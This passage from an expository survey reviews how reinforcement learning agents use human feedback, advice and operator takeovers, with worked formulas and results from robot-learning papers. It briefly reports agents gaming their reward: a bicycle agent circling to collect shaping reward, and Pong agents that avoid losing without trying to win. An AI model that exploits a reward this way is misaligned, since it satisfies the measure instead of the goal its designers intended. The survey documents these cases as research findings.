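They tested eight combinations. In the table, R is the task reward, and w and p shrink after every episode while c stays constant. The last column compares total reward over 500 episodes with that of plain SARSA(λ). The names "reward shaping," "Q augmentation," "action biasing" and "control sharing" come from their later work.

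| Method | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′ = R + w·H(s,a) | Better |
| Extra input | H(s,a) becomes an additional input for estimating Q | Worse |
| Pre-training | Q starts as an approximation of c·H(s,a) | No reliable gain |
| Q augmentation | Q′ = Q + c·H(s,a), for choosing actions and for updating Q | Better |
| Extra action | The agent can choose "do whatever has the highest H" | Better with one model, worse with the other |
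| Action biasing | Choose the action with the highest Q + w·H(s,a), but update Q as usual | Best |
| Control sharing | With probability p, take the action with the highest H | Second best |
| Potential | R′ = R + c·(φ(now) − φ(before)), where φ(s) is the highest H in state s | Little effect |

The task was mountain car again. Knox and Stone used two of the 19 trainers' models, the best one and one of roughly average quality, and ran each method at least 30 times. They tried four to six settings of each method's weight and reported results for the best setting, which someone with a new task could not know in advance.

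Action biasing earned the most total reward with both models and nearly tied for the best performance in the last 100 episodes. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more over the whole run than an agent that simply followed the model. This comparison is demanding because such an agent performs well from the first episode. Plain learners that trained for 1,000 episodes still finished behind almost all the combinations that had beaten them after 500.

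Pre-training Q on H did not reliably beat plain learning. Knox and Stone noticed that three of the four worst methods altered the Q-function at the start. They suggest that the learning settings, tuned for the original Q-function, no longer suited the altered one. H and Q also measure different things, since H predicts approval between −1 and 1, while Q in this task predicts how many steps remain.

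### How fast the influence fades

The methods with a shrinking weight multiplied it by 0.98 after every episode, so it falls to 50 percent of its starting value after 34 episodes, 13 percent after 100 and 0.004 percent after 500. In control sharing, this weight is p, which starts at 1, so the trainer's model makes every choice in the first episode. Over 500 episodes of equal length, it would make about a tenth of all choices.

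In action biasing, the agent stops following the trainer's model sooner in states where the values it has learned from the task reward contradict that model more strongly. Suppose the trainer's model H gives 0.8 for accelerating left and −0.4 for right, and its weight w starts at 10. The agent has learned from the task reward that left is worth −60 and right −58. At first, left scores −60 + 8 = −52 and right scores −58 − 4 = −62, so the car goes left. H is 1.2 higher for left and the learned value is 2 higher for right, so the choice flips when w falls below 2/1.2, or about 1.67, which takes 89 episodes. If the learned value were 6 higher for right, the flip would take only 35 episodes.

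Knox and Stone concluded that gentle, smoothly fading influence from human feedback is associated with good performance. But their experiment cannot separate the effect of fading from other differences between the methods, because they tested no method both with and without fading. Q augmentation also performed well with a constant weight.

### Why optimistic starting values undo the guidance

A plain learner in mountain car does best if all its action values start at 0. Since the agent loses a point at every step, 0 is far too optimistic, and any action it tries soon looks worse than the untried ones. This pushes the agent to try everything.

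With a trainer's model, the same effect works against the guidance. The model steers the car towards good actions, and their values fall to, say, −20 as the agent tries them. The actions that the trainer would reject stay at 0 because the agent hasn't tried them. The good actions now look worse than the bad ones, and the agent can correct this only by trying the bad ones.

Knox and Stone therefore also started the values at about −120, the return of a policy that reaches the goal in 120 steps. If the guided car gets there in 100 steps, the values of its actions rise towards −100 while those of untried actions stay at −120. Nearly all the combinations worked better with these lower starting values. The benefit depends on good guidance, because a model that led the car to the goal in 300 steps would push the values of the guided actions below −120.

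### Influencing choices or changing the reward

Two years later, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested the four successful methods again and added a second task, cart pole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. Knox and Stone compared each method's total reward and final performance with those of plain learning and of an agent that only followed H. Action biasing and control sharing passed all four comparisons on both tasks. Reward shaping made no significant difference on cart pole, even at its best setting.

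Their explanation is that reward shaping guides exploration only indirectly. It changes the reward, which gradually changes the values, which then change the agent's choices. Action biasing and control sharing change the choices immediately and leave the agent to learn accurate values from the task reward. The four methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action and the less they interfered with the updates to Q.

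This ranking depends on the quality of the advice. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared the same four methods using a simulated adviser that gave an instruction at every step of cart pole. When half of the instructions were right, all four methods did far worse than plain learning, and control sharing never settled on a policy. When 51 percent were right, reward shaping slightly beat plain learning. Yu and colleagues conclude that methods acting directly on choices suffer most from a trainer's errors. But with ten human volunteers playing a small version of Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing again did better than the other two.

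### Letting the trainer come back

A weight that only shrinks does not suit a trainer who wants to step in later. The 2012 paper therefore introduced a module that raises the influence of H wherever the trainer has recently been active and lowers it elsewhere.

The module describes each situation by a list of features, f, with values between 0 and 1. A feature has a high value when the car is in a particular region of positions and speeds. For each feature, the module also stores a trace in a list e, which records how recently the trainer was active there. During training, the trace grows by 0.2 times the feature's value at each step, up to a maximum of 1. At all other times, every trace shrinks by a constant factor. The weight on H is then

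β = c × (e·f) / ‖f‖

where e·f multiplies each trace by its feature and adds the results, ‖f‖ is the sum of the features, and c sets the maximum weight.

Suppose three features have traces of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and c is 100, the value Knox and Stone used for action biasing in mountain car. In a situation with feature values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the weighted sum is 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, so β is 82. With feature values of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.05 and β is only 5, because the trainer has hardly been active in that region. If the trainer permanently stops giving feedback, all the traces shrink towards zero and the task reward takes over everywhere.

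### Early training against later training

The module made it possible to test whether human feedback is more useful at the beginning of training. In mountain car, the trainer gave feedback either for the first 16 episodes or for 12 episodes after the agent had practised alone for 20 episodes. In cart pole, the trainer gave it either for the first 12 episodes or for 8 episodes after 25 episodes of solo practice. A session took about 8 minutes in mountain car and 15 in cart pole.

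The early and late groups both did better than plain learners, and the early group had the higher average reward over the whole run. But each condition had only three runs, an author did the training, and the differences were not statistically significant. The early group also got four more episodes of training, and the late group's average included 20 or 25 episodes without help.

Knox and Stone addressed this last problem with a second comparison. They excluded the late group's solo episodes and cut the same number from the end of the early group's runs, so that both counts began when the trainer started giving feedback. Agents that had practised alone first did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite their shorter training. Early feedback avoids a long period of poor performance, but a minute of the trainer's time may achieve more once the agent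 has some experience. Early feedback is therefore most useful when failures have serious consequences, and later feedback when the trainer has little time.

Yu and colleagues also compared schedules in Pac-Man and found that advice concentrated at the start worked far better than advice spread evenly or saved for the end. However, their set-up steadily reduced the weight on human input from 1 to 0 over the 30,000 episodes, so late advice had little influence regardless of its quality.

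### When the best policy stays the same

An extra reward that never fades can change which policy is best. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) describe a 1998 agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal. An extra reward that seemed reasonable led it to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. An engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might rise as the agent nears the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

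F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose state A has a potential of 2, state B has a potential of 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and moving back earns 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2. Since the second step counts for 0.9 as much, the round trip is worth 2.5 − 2.88 = −0.38. Waiting in A for two steps earns −0.2 per step, which also comes to −0.38 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth instead of waiting.

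The same cancellation happens on every route, because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving. Over an endless run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If episodes end, the final state must have a potential of zero for this to hold.

The 1999 paper also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of extra reward may make a worse policy look best, unless it only rescales the original reward. According to Ng and colleagues, some well-known failures of reward shaping came from these other kinds of reward.

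Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with these extra rewards learns exactly as it would if its action values started higher by Φ(s). Potential-based shaping therefore needs no fading schedule, because experience gradually overwrites the starting values. Badly chosen potentials can still slow learning. The result may also help explain why the potential method had so little effect in the 2010 tests. A potential that depends only on the state raises the values of all actions in that state equally, so it does not directly favour any of them. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers mostly compare actions within a state and give little information about which states are better.

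Action biasing instead protects the best policy by updating Q from the task reward alone. Once the weight on human feedback reaches zero, the agent is an ordinary learner whose earlier experience was guided by that feedback. It will find the best policy if the underlying algorithm would have found it anyway, which requires the agent to keep exploring. In reward shaping with a fading weight, the learned values also contain old human rewards, which the agent has to unlearn. GUIDE, which adds human ratings to the task reward at a constant weight, has neither form of protection.

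Q augmentation is a special case because the influence of H cancels out even at a constant weight. The agent chooses actions by Q + c·H and also corrects that same sum towards the true task value. Q therefore settles at the true value minus c·H, so the sum equals the true value. Knox and Stone point out that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, the method is equivalent to a known form of potential-based shaping. This could explain why it worked without a fading schedule.

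Most people can't express their advice as a potential. An earlier method tried to learn a potential from arbitrary advice while the agent trained, and its inventors claimed that this left the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The method corrected for the potential's starting value, but the potential kept changing during training. In a grid of four squares, an agent whose adviser rewarded it for moving away from the goal never learned the best route. A corrected version learned it, but good advice made the agent learn more slowly than no advice.

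Their own solution, policy invariant explicit shaping, is close to action biasing. The agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice, and adds them only when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice falls in equal steps, reaching zero after a set number of episodes. Agents using this method found the best route even with the bad adviser, and good advice made them faster.

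Choosing how fast the advice should fade remains a problem. For the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues let the bad advice fade over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50, but a user could not make that choice without knowing how good the advice is. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this dependence on a preset schedule as a weakness and proposes fading good advice slowly and bad advice quickly.

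### Deep networks and a trainer who leaves

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) applied action biasing to neural networks. One network learns Q from the task reward, another learns H from human feedback, and the agent combines the two only when it chooses an action. The weight on H shrinks towards zero at every step.

Arakawa and colleagues also simulated trainers more realistically than most earlier studies had. Their trainers answered only "good" or "bad", reacted up to two steps late, missed some actions, and eventually left for good. In a maze and a taxi game, DQN-TAMER learned faster and performed better by the end than Deep TAMER, a plain learner, and a learner that added feedback to the reward. It also coped well with the trainer's departure, which hurt the earlier methods.

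A later survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), describes these gains as slight and the simulated trainers as probably unrepresentative of real people. The simulated trainers approved every move that shortened the distance to the target, whereas real people tend to give too much positive feedback and change their standards as the agent improves.

In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) switch the guidance off abruptly. The trainer answers with a direction, such as "more to the left", and a model learns from these answers to correct the agent's actions. During reinforcement learning, the model corrects the agent in every second episode and stops after a fixed number of episodes. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 answers from a program reduced the number of training steps by about a third. Good-or-bad feedback, also from a program,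 needed five times as many answers for the same gain. In a final test, team members gave 500 answers in under 40 minutes to train a four-legged robot in simulation, and the robot then found its way through real obstacle courses with few collisions.

### Advice from someone who is unsure

An adviser can also give all the guidance before the agent takes its first step. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, tested this on a 12-by-12 grid that represents a frozen lake with holes. The adviser rates some squares from −2 to 2, and the system uses the ratings to adjust the agent's starting policy. The agent then goes on learning from that starting point, so there is no fading schedule.

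Each piece of advice comes with an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. Without advice, the agent moves in each of the four directions with 25 percent probability. Suppose the adviser gives a neighbouring square the top rating and doesn't mention the others. Under Dagenais and David's formulas, the probability of moving there rises to 57 percent if u is 0, to 38 percent if u is 0.4, and to 28 percent if u is 0.8.

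The agent made 10,000 attempts and earned 1 point each time it reached the goal. The table gives the average scores with one human adviser, who rated either 10 or 5 percent of the squares. Without advice, the agent scored 698.

| Uncertainty | 10% of squares rated | 5% of squares rated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

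When the adviser was certain, rating about seven squares raised the score more than elevenfold. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, the gains were not statistically significant.

The adviser was one of the authors and knew the whole map, and the experimenters set the uncertainty artificially. The study therefore tested sound advice given with less confidence, not wrong advice given with confidence. Confident wrong advice could do lasting harm, because under the same formulas a rating of −2 with no uncertainty sets the probability of moving to the rated square to zero before practice begins. If the square is safe, the agent may never learn this.

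## Human takeovers that become rarer as a robot learns

Advice and demonstrations given before practice mostly show a robot how to succeed. When the robot follows its own policy, it soon gets into trouble they don't cover, such as wedging a plug against the edge of a port. A person watching can then take over, free the plug and hand control back, which gives the robot an example of what to do in a situation it actually reaches. As the robot learns to avoid or escape such situations, the person has less to correct. Supporters of this approach therefore let the person withdraw as the robot improves, instead of choosing a handover time or a fading schedule in advance.

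Many recent robot studies of takeovers build on HIL-SERL or compare their results with it. Luo and colleagues, who used this system for the USB insertions, also used it to train robots to assemble a car dashboard and an IKEA shelf, fit a timing belt with two arms, flip an object in a pan, and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. Training took between one and two and a half hours, and almost all tasks ended with near-perfect success rates. On average, success rates were about twice as high as with imitation learning from the same amount of human data, and the robots worked 1.8 times as fast.

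### How a takeover becomes training data

Before practice starts, an operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations and collects examples for the success classifier. Two programs, the actor and the learner, then run at the same time. The actor moves the robot according to the current policy and records the state, action, reward and next state at every step. The learner uses these records to improve the policy and regularly sends the actor a new version.

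The operator watches the robot and keeps a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers it, within reach. Moving the knob overrides the policy. During a takeover, the actor keeps recording, but it records the operator's actions instead of the policy's.

The records go into two replay buffers, stores that the learner draws on repeatedly. The demonstration buffer starts with the demonstrations, and the practice buffer receives everything that happens during training. Lin and colleagues note that takeover steps go into both. For every update, the learner takes half of its batch from each buffer.

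This gives takeovers extra weight. Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,500 steps and the robot has practised for 10,000 steps, of which the operator steered 1,500. The demonstration buffer holds 4,000 steps and the practice buffer 10,000. A batch of 256 steps draws 128 from each buffer. Each takeover step appears on average 128/4,000 + 128/10,000 = 0.045 times per batch, while a step that the policy took alone appears 0.013 times. About 147 of the 256 steps are human-steered, although the operator was in control for 15 percent of the practice. Even if the operator never takes over again, at least half of every batch will come from a person.

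The learning algorithm, RLPD, is *off-policy*, so it can learn from an action no matter who chose it. Suppose an operator frees a jammed plug by a roundabout route and inserts it 60 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the rescue's first action has a value of about 0.30. If the robot later finds a way to do it in 20 steps, the first action of that route has a value of 0.67, and the policy shifts toward the shorter route, whereas an imitation learner would keep copying the operator's detour.

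HIL-SERL's predecessor, SERL, learns from demonstrations and its own practice, without takeovers. Luo and colleagues consider takeovers crucial for tasks that a robot can hardly learn from scratch. Nothing in HIL-SERL's algorithm directly lowers the intervention rate. The rate falls when the operator sees less to correct, so it depends on the operator's patience as well as the policy's skill.

### A single demonstration in place of the operator

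Liu and colleagues studied when HIL-SERL needs its operator to intervene. This commonly happens when the arm hovers around one spot, moves away from the target because its value estimates are wrong, or runs into an obstacle. The arm can also get physically stuck close to the target. Their system, AutoSERL, uses rules and one demonstration to do the operator's job in all four situations.

The demonstration is a path of recorded hand positions. A window covers a stretch of this path and moves forward by one point per time step while the policy is in control. At each step, the software finds the point in the window nearest to the robot's hand. If that point is more than 2 cm away, a motion planner moves the hand to within 5 mm of it. An arm that hovers in one place will eventually trigger a correction because the window keeps moving forward. To avoid pulling the arm back along the path, the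 software ignores points behind the hand, meaning those at an angle of more than 90 degrees to the direction of the path.

A second rule deals with a stuck arm. If the nearest point on the path has shifted by less than 5 mm over 20 steps, and the arm is in the stretch where it should be making contact, the robot retreats to a safe position and then replays the demonstration up to the point of stable contact. When Liu and colleagues removed only this rule, AutoSERL did worse than SERL, because the window sometimes pulled the arm into positions it couldn't escape.

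The guidance ends after the first successful episode with fewer than 10 interventions. From then on, the robot trains by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The table shows how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL had to train to succeed in all 50 test episodes, and how SERL did after the same training time as AutoSERL. HIL-SERL and SERL were each given 20 demonstrations, and AutoSERL was given one.

| Task | AutoSERL, minutes to 50/50 | SERL after the same time | HIL-SERL, minutes to 50/50 |
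|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 | 20/50 | 6 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 0/50 | 8 |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 33 | 0/50 | 48 |
| Hanging a correction tape | 25 | 6/50 | 60 |
| Hanging a spoon | 35 | 0/50 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 0/50 | 45 |

AutoSERL was at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks. In plug insertion, its trained policy also did more than replay the demonstration, finishing in 54 steps where the demonstration took 99.

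However, every attempt in these comparisons began from the same arrangement, which suits a method that pulls the arm towards a fixed path. When Liu and colleagues varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, they left the guidance on throughout training, so they did not test whether their rule for ending it works under varied conditions. A person still marked each attempt as a success or failure. The table compares training times, not the time people spent helping.

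AutoSERL did less well when Lin and colleagues tried it on five tasks of their own. Its average success rate was 74 percent, and the operator still had to steer for 14 percent of the training steps. In one task, the robot had to lift a ring and move it elsewhere. When the gripper missed, AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path, and the arm continued without the ring. The demonstration included no failed grasp, so it didn't show how to open the gripper and try again.

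### Learning when to step in and when to let go

Distance from a path is a crude sign of trouble, since a robot can stray and still make progress. In *UniIntervene* (2026), Deng, Gao and colleagues look for stalled progress instead. They first train a network on recorded attempts to estimate how far along the task is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The halfway point of a successful attempt, for example, is labeled 0.5, while every step of a failed attempt is labeled 0.

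During practice, the system checks whether this estimate, V, has risen by at least 0.005 per step over the last eight steps. It computes

risk = (1 − V) × (g₀ + 0.9g₁ + 0.9²g₂ + … + 0.9⁷g₇)

where each g is the shortfall at one step, 0.005 minus the rise in V, and g₀ belongs to the latest step. Suppose V has been stuck at 0.3. Each shortfall is 0.005 and the weights add up to 5.7, so the risk is 0.7 × 0.005 × 5.7 = 0.02. If V had instead climbed to 0.3 by 0.01 per step, the risk would be −0.02.

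A logistic function turns the risk into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.505 and 0.495, and the system takes over at 0.5. By this formula, it takes over whenever average progress, weighted toward recent steps, falls below half a percent of the task per step. A brief dip does not trigger a takeover if the surrounding steps went well enough, which matters because a robot often has to pause or back up while it aligns a part or changes its grip.

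To choose where to steer, the system then searches a memory of 120 to 240 examples from earlier attempts at the task, each of which pairs a situation with a better one that followed it. It finds the situation most similar to the current one, then uses a separate recovery policy for eight steps to move towards the better situation paired with it. A person can still take over if that fails.

Compared with HIL-SERL alone, UniIntervene raised the average success rate over five tasks from 81 to 88 percent and reduced the human intervention rate from 34.3 to 14.6 percent. Each task had only 20 test episodes, and UniIntervene's lead was one episode on three tasks and two episodes on the other two. The drop in human intervention is stronger evidence, because it appeared on every task and covers three training runs. But the intervention rate is averaged over all of training, so it does not show how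 much help the robots needed at the end.

UniIntervene learns its progress estimates before practice begins and then keeps them fixed. They may not suit the policy later, when it can manage situations that once required a rescue. The successor system, UniIntervene++ by Lin and colleagues, learns during practice which of three controllers should be in charge:

- the policy that is being trained;
- a trajectory correction, which moves the hand towards a point on a successful demonstration;
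- CodePolicy, a program that locates the objects and plans a sequence of movements and gripper commands.

A scheduler estimates the future reward from choosing each controller, then subtracts a fixed penalty for calling either kind of help and a further penalty for time. If the resulting estimates are 0.60 for letting the policy continue and 0.70 for a trajectory correction, the scheduler calls the correction. Each controller runs for a limited time, after which the scheduler compares all three again. If the policy later learns to handle the same situation and its estimate rises to 0.75, the scheduler leaves it in control.

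UniIntervene++ reserves stretches of practice in which the policy must act alone, because a scheduler that always chose reliable help would never detect that the policy had improved. The policy passes a stretch if it completes the task, or if the hand makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The next stretches get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after straying or a safety problem.

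In the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent during training, and its success rate in separate tests rose from zero to 88 percent. The average success rate across five tasks was 90 percent, compared with 84 percent for both HIL-SERL and UniIntervene. Human control fell to less than 1 percent of training steps.

Much of this saving came from CodePolicy, a program that already encoded how to do the task. Without it, the success rate was zero on both tasks that Lin and colleagues used to test the parts of the system. Learning when to intervene helped less. The learned scheduler reached 88 and 85 percent, compared with 75 and 80 percent for one that chose among the three controllers at random, with fixed probabilities.

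The comparisons with HIL-SERL also depend on who operates it and how. Its human intervention rate was 30.5 percent in the first paper and 63.1 percent in the second for whiteboard wiping, and 49.8 and 76.6 percent for towel folding. Both papers used the same model of robot arm, and neither explains the difference. A large reduction relative to HIL-SERL may be partly due to an operator who intervened often in the HIL-SERL runs. UniIntervene's rates for whiteboard wiping and tube insertion are identical in the two papers, so they may not come from new runs.

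### Whether the intervention rate reaches zero

On some tasks, a policy improves until it needs no takeovers, but the same method can still depend on a human operator on other tasks.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that has learned from 20 demonstrations, freezes it, and trains a second network to add corrections to its actions. If the frozen policy would move the hand 4 mm to the right and the operator moves it 6 mm, the second network learns to add 2 mm. The operator takes over when the robot seems likely to fail, cause damage or reach a state it can't recover from, and returns control once the robot can recover by itself.

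On an easy peg-in-hole task, the success rate reached 100 percent in about eight minutes, as the intervention rate approached zero. On a harder version, with more variation in the angles of the peg and the gripper, the operator had to help for longer. HIL-SERL generally needed more help on both versions, though its final success rates were similar.

The difference between the methods was clearer on two cable tasks, in which the robot had to lead a cable around a cylinder and then plug in its end. After 45 minutes of training, Res-HIL succeeded in 88 percent of tests with two cameras and 100 percent with three, while HIL-SERL never succeeded with either setup. If the operator is meant to step back only as the robot becomes competent, and it never does, the operator has to decide when to give up.

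Res-HIL also penalizes the robot for the last three steps before a takeover, by 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05 in that order. The reward for success is 10. Only the first two takeovers in an episode carry penalties, so that the penalties do not overwhelm the reward for success when there are many rescues. Without the penalties, the robot reached 92 percent success on the easy peg task but still needed persistent help after 30 minutes.

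*HiFun* (Huang, Huai and colleagues, 2026) trained multi-fingered robot hands on tasks such as driving a screw with a power drill and dispensing liquid from a pipette. Steering an arm and a dozen finger joints at once is very hard for an operator, so the team first taught each hand its finger movements and froze them. During the main training, the policy learned only how to move the arm and when to use the finger skill, and the operator could trigger that skill with a button.

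With HiFun, the intervention rate fell towards zero within an hour on all six tasks, and within about 15 minutes on the fastest ones. A version of HIL-SERL gave the operator the same button but required the policy to control every joint itself. Its intervention rate stayed high, and it did not become autonomous within the hour. Its average final success rate was 14 percent, compared with 98 percent for HiFun. Easier takeovers were therefore not enough on their own, because the policy also needed a problem small enough to learn in the time available.

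Huang and colleagues point out that success rates during training can hide this dependence, because a task completed through a takeover counts as a success. A robot rescued every time would appear to succeed every time. The intervention rate includes these rescues, but it can also fall because the operator becomes more tolerant. Sound evidence of independence requires both a low intervention rate under a consistent rule for taking over and a high success rate in tests without help.

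Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*. They trained a 16-joint robot hand with a system called WHIRL. Under a fixed rule used for every method, the operator pressed a foot pedal only if the robot was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object or had visibly lost its grip, and released the pedal once the danger had passed. Pressing the pedal had no effect during the final tests.

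WHIRL uses past takeovers to predict future ones. Given an action, the networks in its small world model predict the next state, the reward, whether the episode will end, and the probability that the operator will take over at the next step. The policy learns to avoid actions that are likely to lead to a takeover. If an action raises the predicted chance of a takeover from 10 to 60 percent, the action's score drops by 0.2 points, on a scale where a certain success is worth 10.

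On the three tasks that involved picking up an object, the intervention rate reached zero both with WHIRL and with a version that had no world model, but it reached zero sooner with WHIRL. On a drawer-pulling task, the rate ended at 1.8 percent with WHIRL and 11.3 percent with the other version. In tests without human help, WHIRL opened the drawer in 19 of 20 attempts and the other version in 15 of 20. Each method had one training run per task. There was one operator, who knew which method was running, so the fixed rule limits bias but doesn't rule it out.

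Res-HIL applies the warning as a penalty on the reward, so it enters the action values. In WHIRL, Yin and colleagues keep the warning out of the action values and apply it only when they update the policy, because a takeover may reflect the operator's habits more than any real danger. Knox and Stone's action biasing kept human feedback out of the values for a similar reason. But action biasing fades, while WHIRL's penalty keeps a constant weight, so a cautious operator who steps in too early could go on steering the policy away from good actions. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a much more or less cautious operator may require recalibration.

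### Clumsy and badly timed takeovers

Operators also make mistakes while they are in control. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, measured how consistently people steer a robot that has to hang a decorative knot on a hook. Over 20 demonstrations, people picked up the knot in much the same way, but their actions varied widely where the task required precision. Copying them is useful for the pickup but may teach the robot bad habits in the parts that require precision.

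Their method, SiLRI, therefore decides separately for each state how closely to follow the operator. One network learns to predict what the operator would do and how much the operator's actions vary. The policy then minimises

loss = (−Q + λ × d) / (1 + λ)

where Q is the estimated value of the policy's action and d is the squared difference between that action and the predicted human one. When λ is large, the policy imitates the operator. When λ is close to zero, it follows its own value estimates.

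Another network adjusts λ for each state. It raises λ where d exceeds 6σ + 0.1, where σ is the spread of the human actions, and lowers it elsewhere. Suppose d is 0.4. If people act consistently in that state and σ is 0.02, the limit is 0.22, so λ rises and pulls the policy towards the operator's actions. If σ is 0.10, the limit is 0.70, so λ falls and leaves the policy free to find better actions.

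In the knot task, SiLRI reached a stable success rate of 100 percent after 60 minutes. HG-DAgger, which only imitates demonstrations and takeovers, learned faster than the reinforcement learning methods in the first ten minutes, but in this task its success rate dropped to 40 percent as poor corrections accumulated. In a test on closing the lid of a bin, a version of SiLRI with λ fixed at 0.5 also improved quickly at first and later declined. Human actions are a good guide for a policy early in training, but can hold it back once it has started to do better.

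Removing imitation entirely can make learning slower or less successful. Without it, SiLRI took about 13 minutes longer to learn the lid task. Res-HIL reached only 20 percent success on the easy peg task without learning directly from the operator's actions.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. Between 50 and 60 minutes into training, SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74 percent. HG-DAgger averaged 63 percent at 60 minutes, with a low of 40 percent. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning depends less on the operator's skill, but each method had only one run per operator, so chance could account for part of the difference.

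The timing of takeovers matters too. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed training and made the policy too reliant on help. Their standard procedure for operators calls for full intervention in the first three to five episodes. These early takeovers give the robot successful attempts that its own policy can't yet produce. Later, the robot has to make some mistakes and deal with them to learn what its actions lead to.

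Liu and colleagues directly tested when to stop guidance, although their helper was automatic. They trained a robot to open a drawer under three rules. When the guidance never ended, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. They suggest that the policy had come to depend on corrections, and that slow, careful movements were triggering needless rescues. Ending the guidance after a success with fewer than 10 interventions worked better than never ending it or using a limit of 50, which is easier to meet and so ends the guidance earlier. These results come from one task, and the best limit for a human operator could be quite different.

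### Rules for ending takeovers

The systems differ in what they measure before control changes hands, and in whether the person can get it back.

| System | What decides | Threshold | Can control return to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | The operator's judgement | None fixed | Yes, at any time |
| SiLRI | The operator's judgement, under a written procedure | Full intervention in the first 3 to 5 episodes | Yes |
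| Res-HIL | The operator's judgement of the danger | Starts when failure or damage is likely, ends when the robot can recover | Yes |
| WHIRL | The robot's position and its grip on the object | Starts at the edge of the workspace or when the grip is lost, ends when the danger has passed | Yes, during training |
| AutoSERL | Automatic interventions in a successful episode | Fewer than 10 | Not as part of the method, and the automatic guidance stays off |
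| UniIntervene | Estimated progress over the last eight steps | A score of 0.5 | Yes |
| UniIntervene++ | Expected reward from each controller | The highest one wins | Yes, as a safety override |

Only AutoSERL has a rule for permanently ending human help. In the other systems, help becomes rarer but remains possible, so an operator has to stay available. None of those systems specifies how long the intervention rate must stay at zero before the operator can leave.

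A robot that needs no help under its training conditions may need it again when those conditions change. Zhao and colleagues tested this by moving objects while their trained robots worked, with 15 trials per task. SiLRI's success rate on the knot task fell from 100 to 53 percent. On the bin task, HIL-SERL fell from 93 to 33 percent, while SiLRI fell only from 100 to 93. An operator who left for good because of the undisturbed results would have missed most of these failures. AutoSERL's rule carries a similar risk, because a single good episode switches off the guidance permanently, even if the next one begins with the plug in a different place.

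## Asking for feedback throughout training

An operator who stays beside a robot can help when the plug starts in an unfamiliar place, but has to stand there even when nothing goes wrong. People can instead answer short questions while the agent trains, each taking a few seconds. Researchers who favour this approach argue that nobody can judge behaviour the agent hasn't shown yet, so some questions have to wait until later in training. Christiano and colleagues state this most firmly, concluding that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

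### Practice, questions and reward learning in one loop

The system runs three processes at the same time, so the policy keeps training while a person compares clips. In the first, the policy acts and trains on the reward model's predictions. In the second, the software cuts the resulting behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows pairs of them to the person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare. In the third, the reward model trains on the person's answers and passes its updated predictions to the policy.

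To choose the pairs, the software uses three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person those on which the models disagree most. If the models put the chance that the person will prefer clip A at 90, 50 and 20 percent, the person's answer will correct at least one of them. If they put it at 80, 78 and 82 percent, the answer will probably change little. Disagreement is a crude measure of how useful an answer will be, and on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

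With 700 human comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks without seeing the task reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but with human feedback they never got past the first level of Qbert. The team also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, in less than an hour.

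### All the questions at the start

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. In one version, they collected every comparison at the beginning of training and never updated the reward model with later behaviour. A program made the comparisons using the tasks' true scores, so they contained no human error. This early-only version and the full system both used 700 comparisons for the simulated robots. For the Atari games, the early-only version used 5,000 and the full system 5,500, a gap too small to explain much of any difference in performance.

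The version that used only early feedback performed poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent's paddle misses the ball, it sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but did not win any. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

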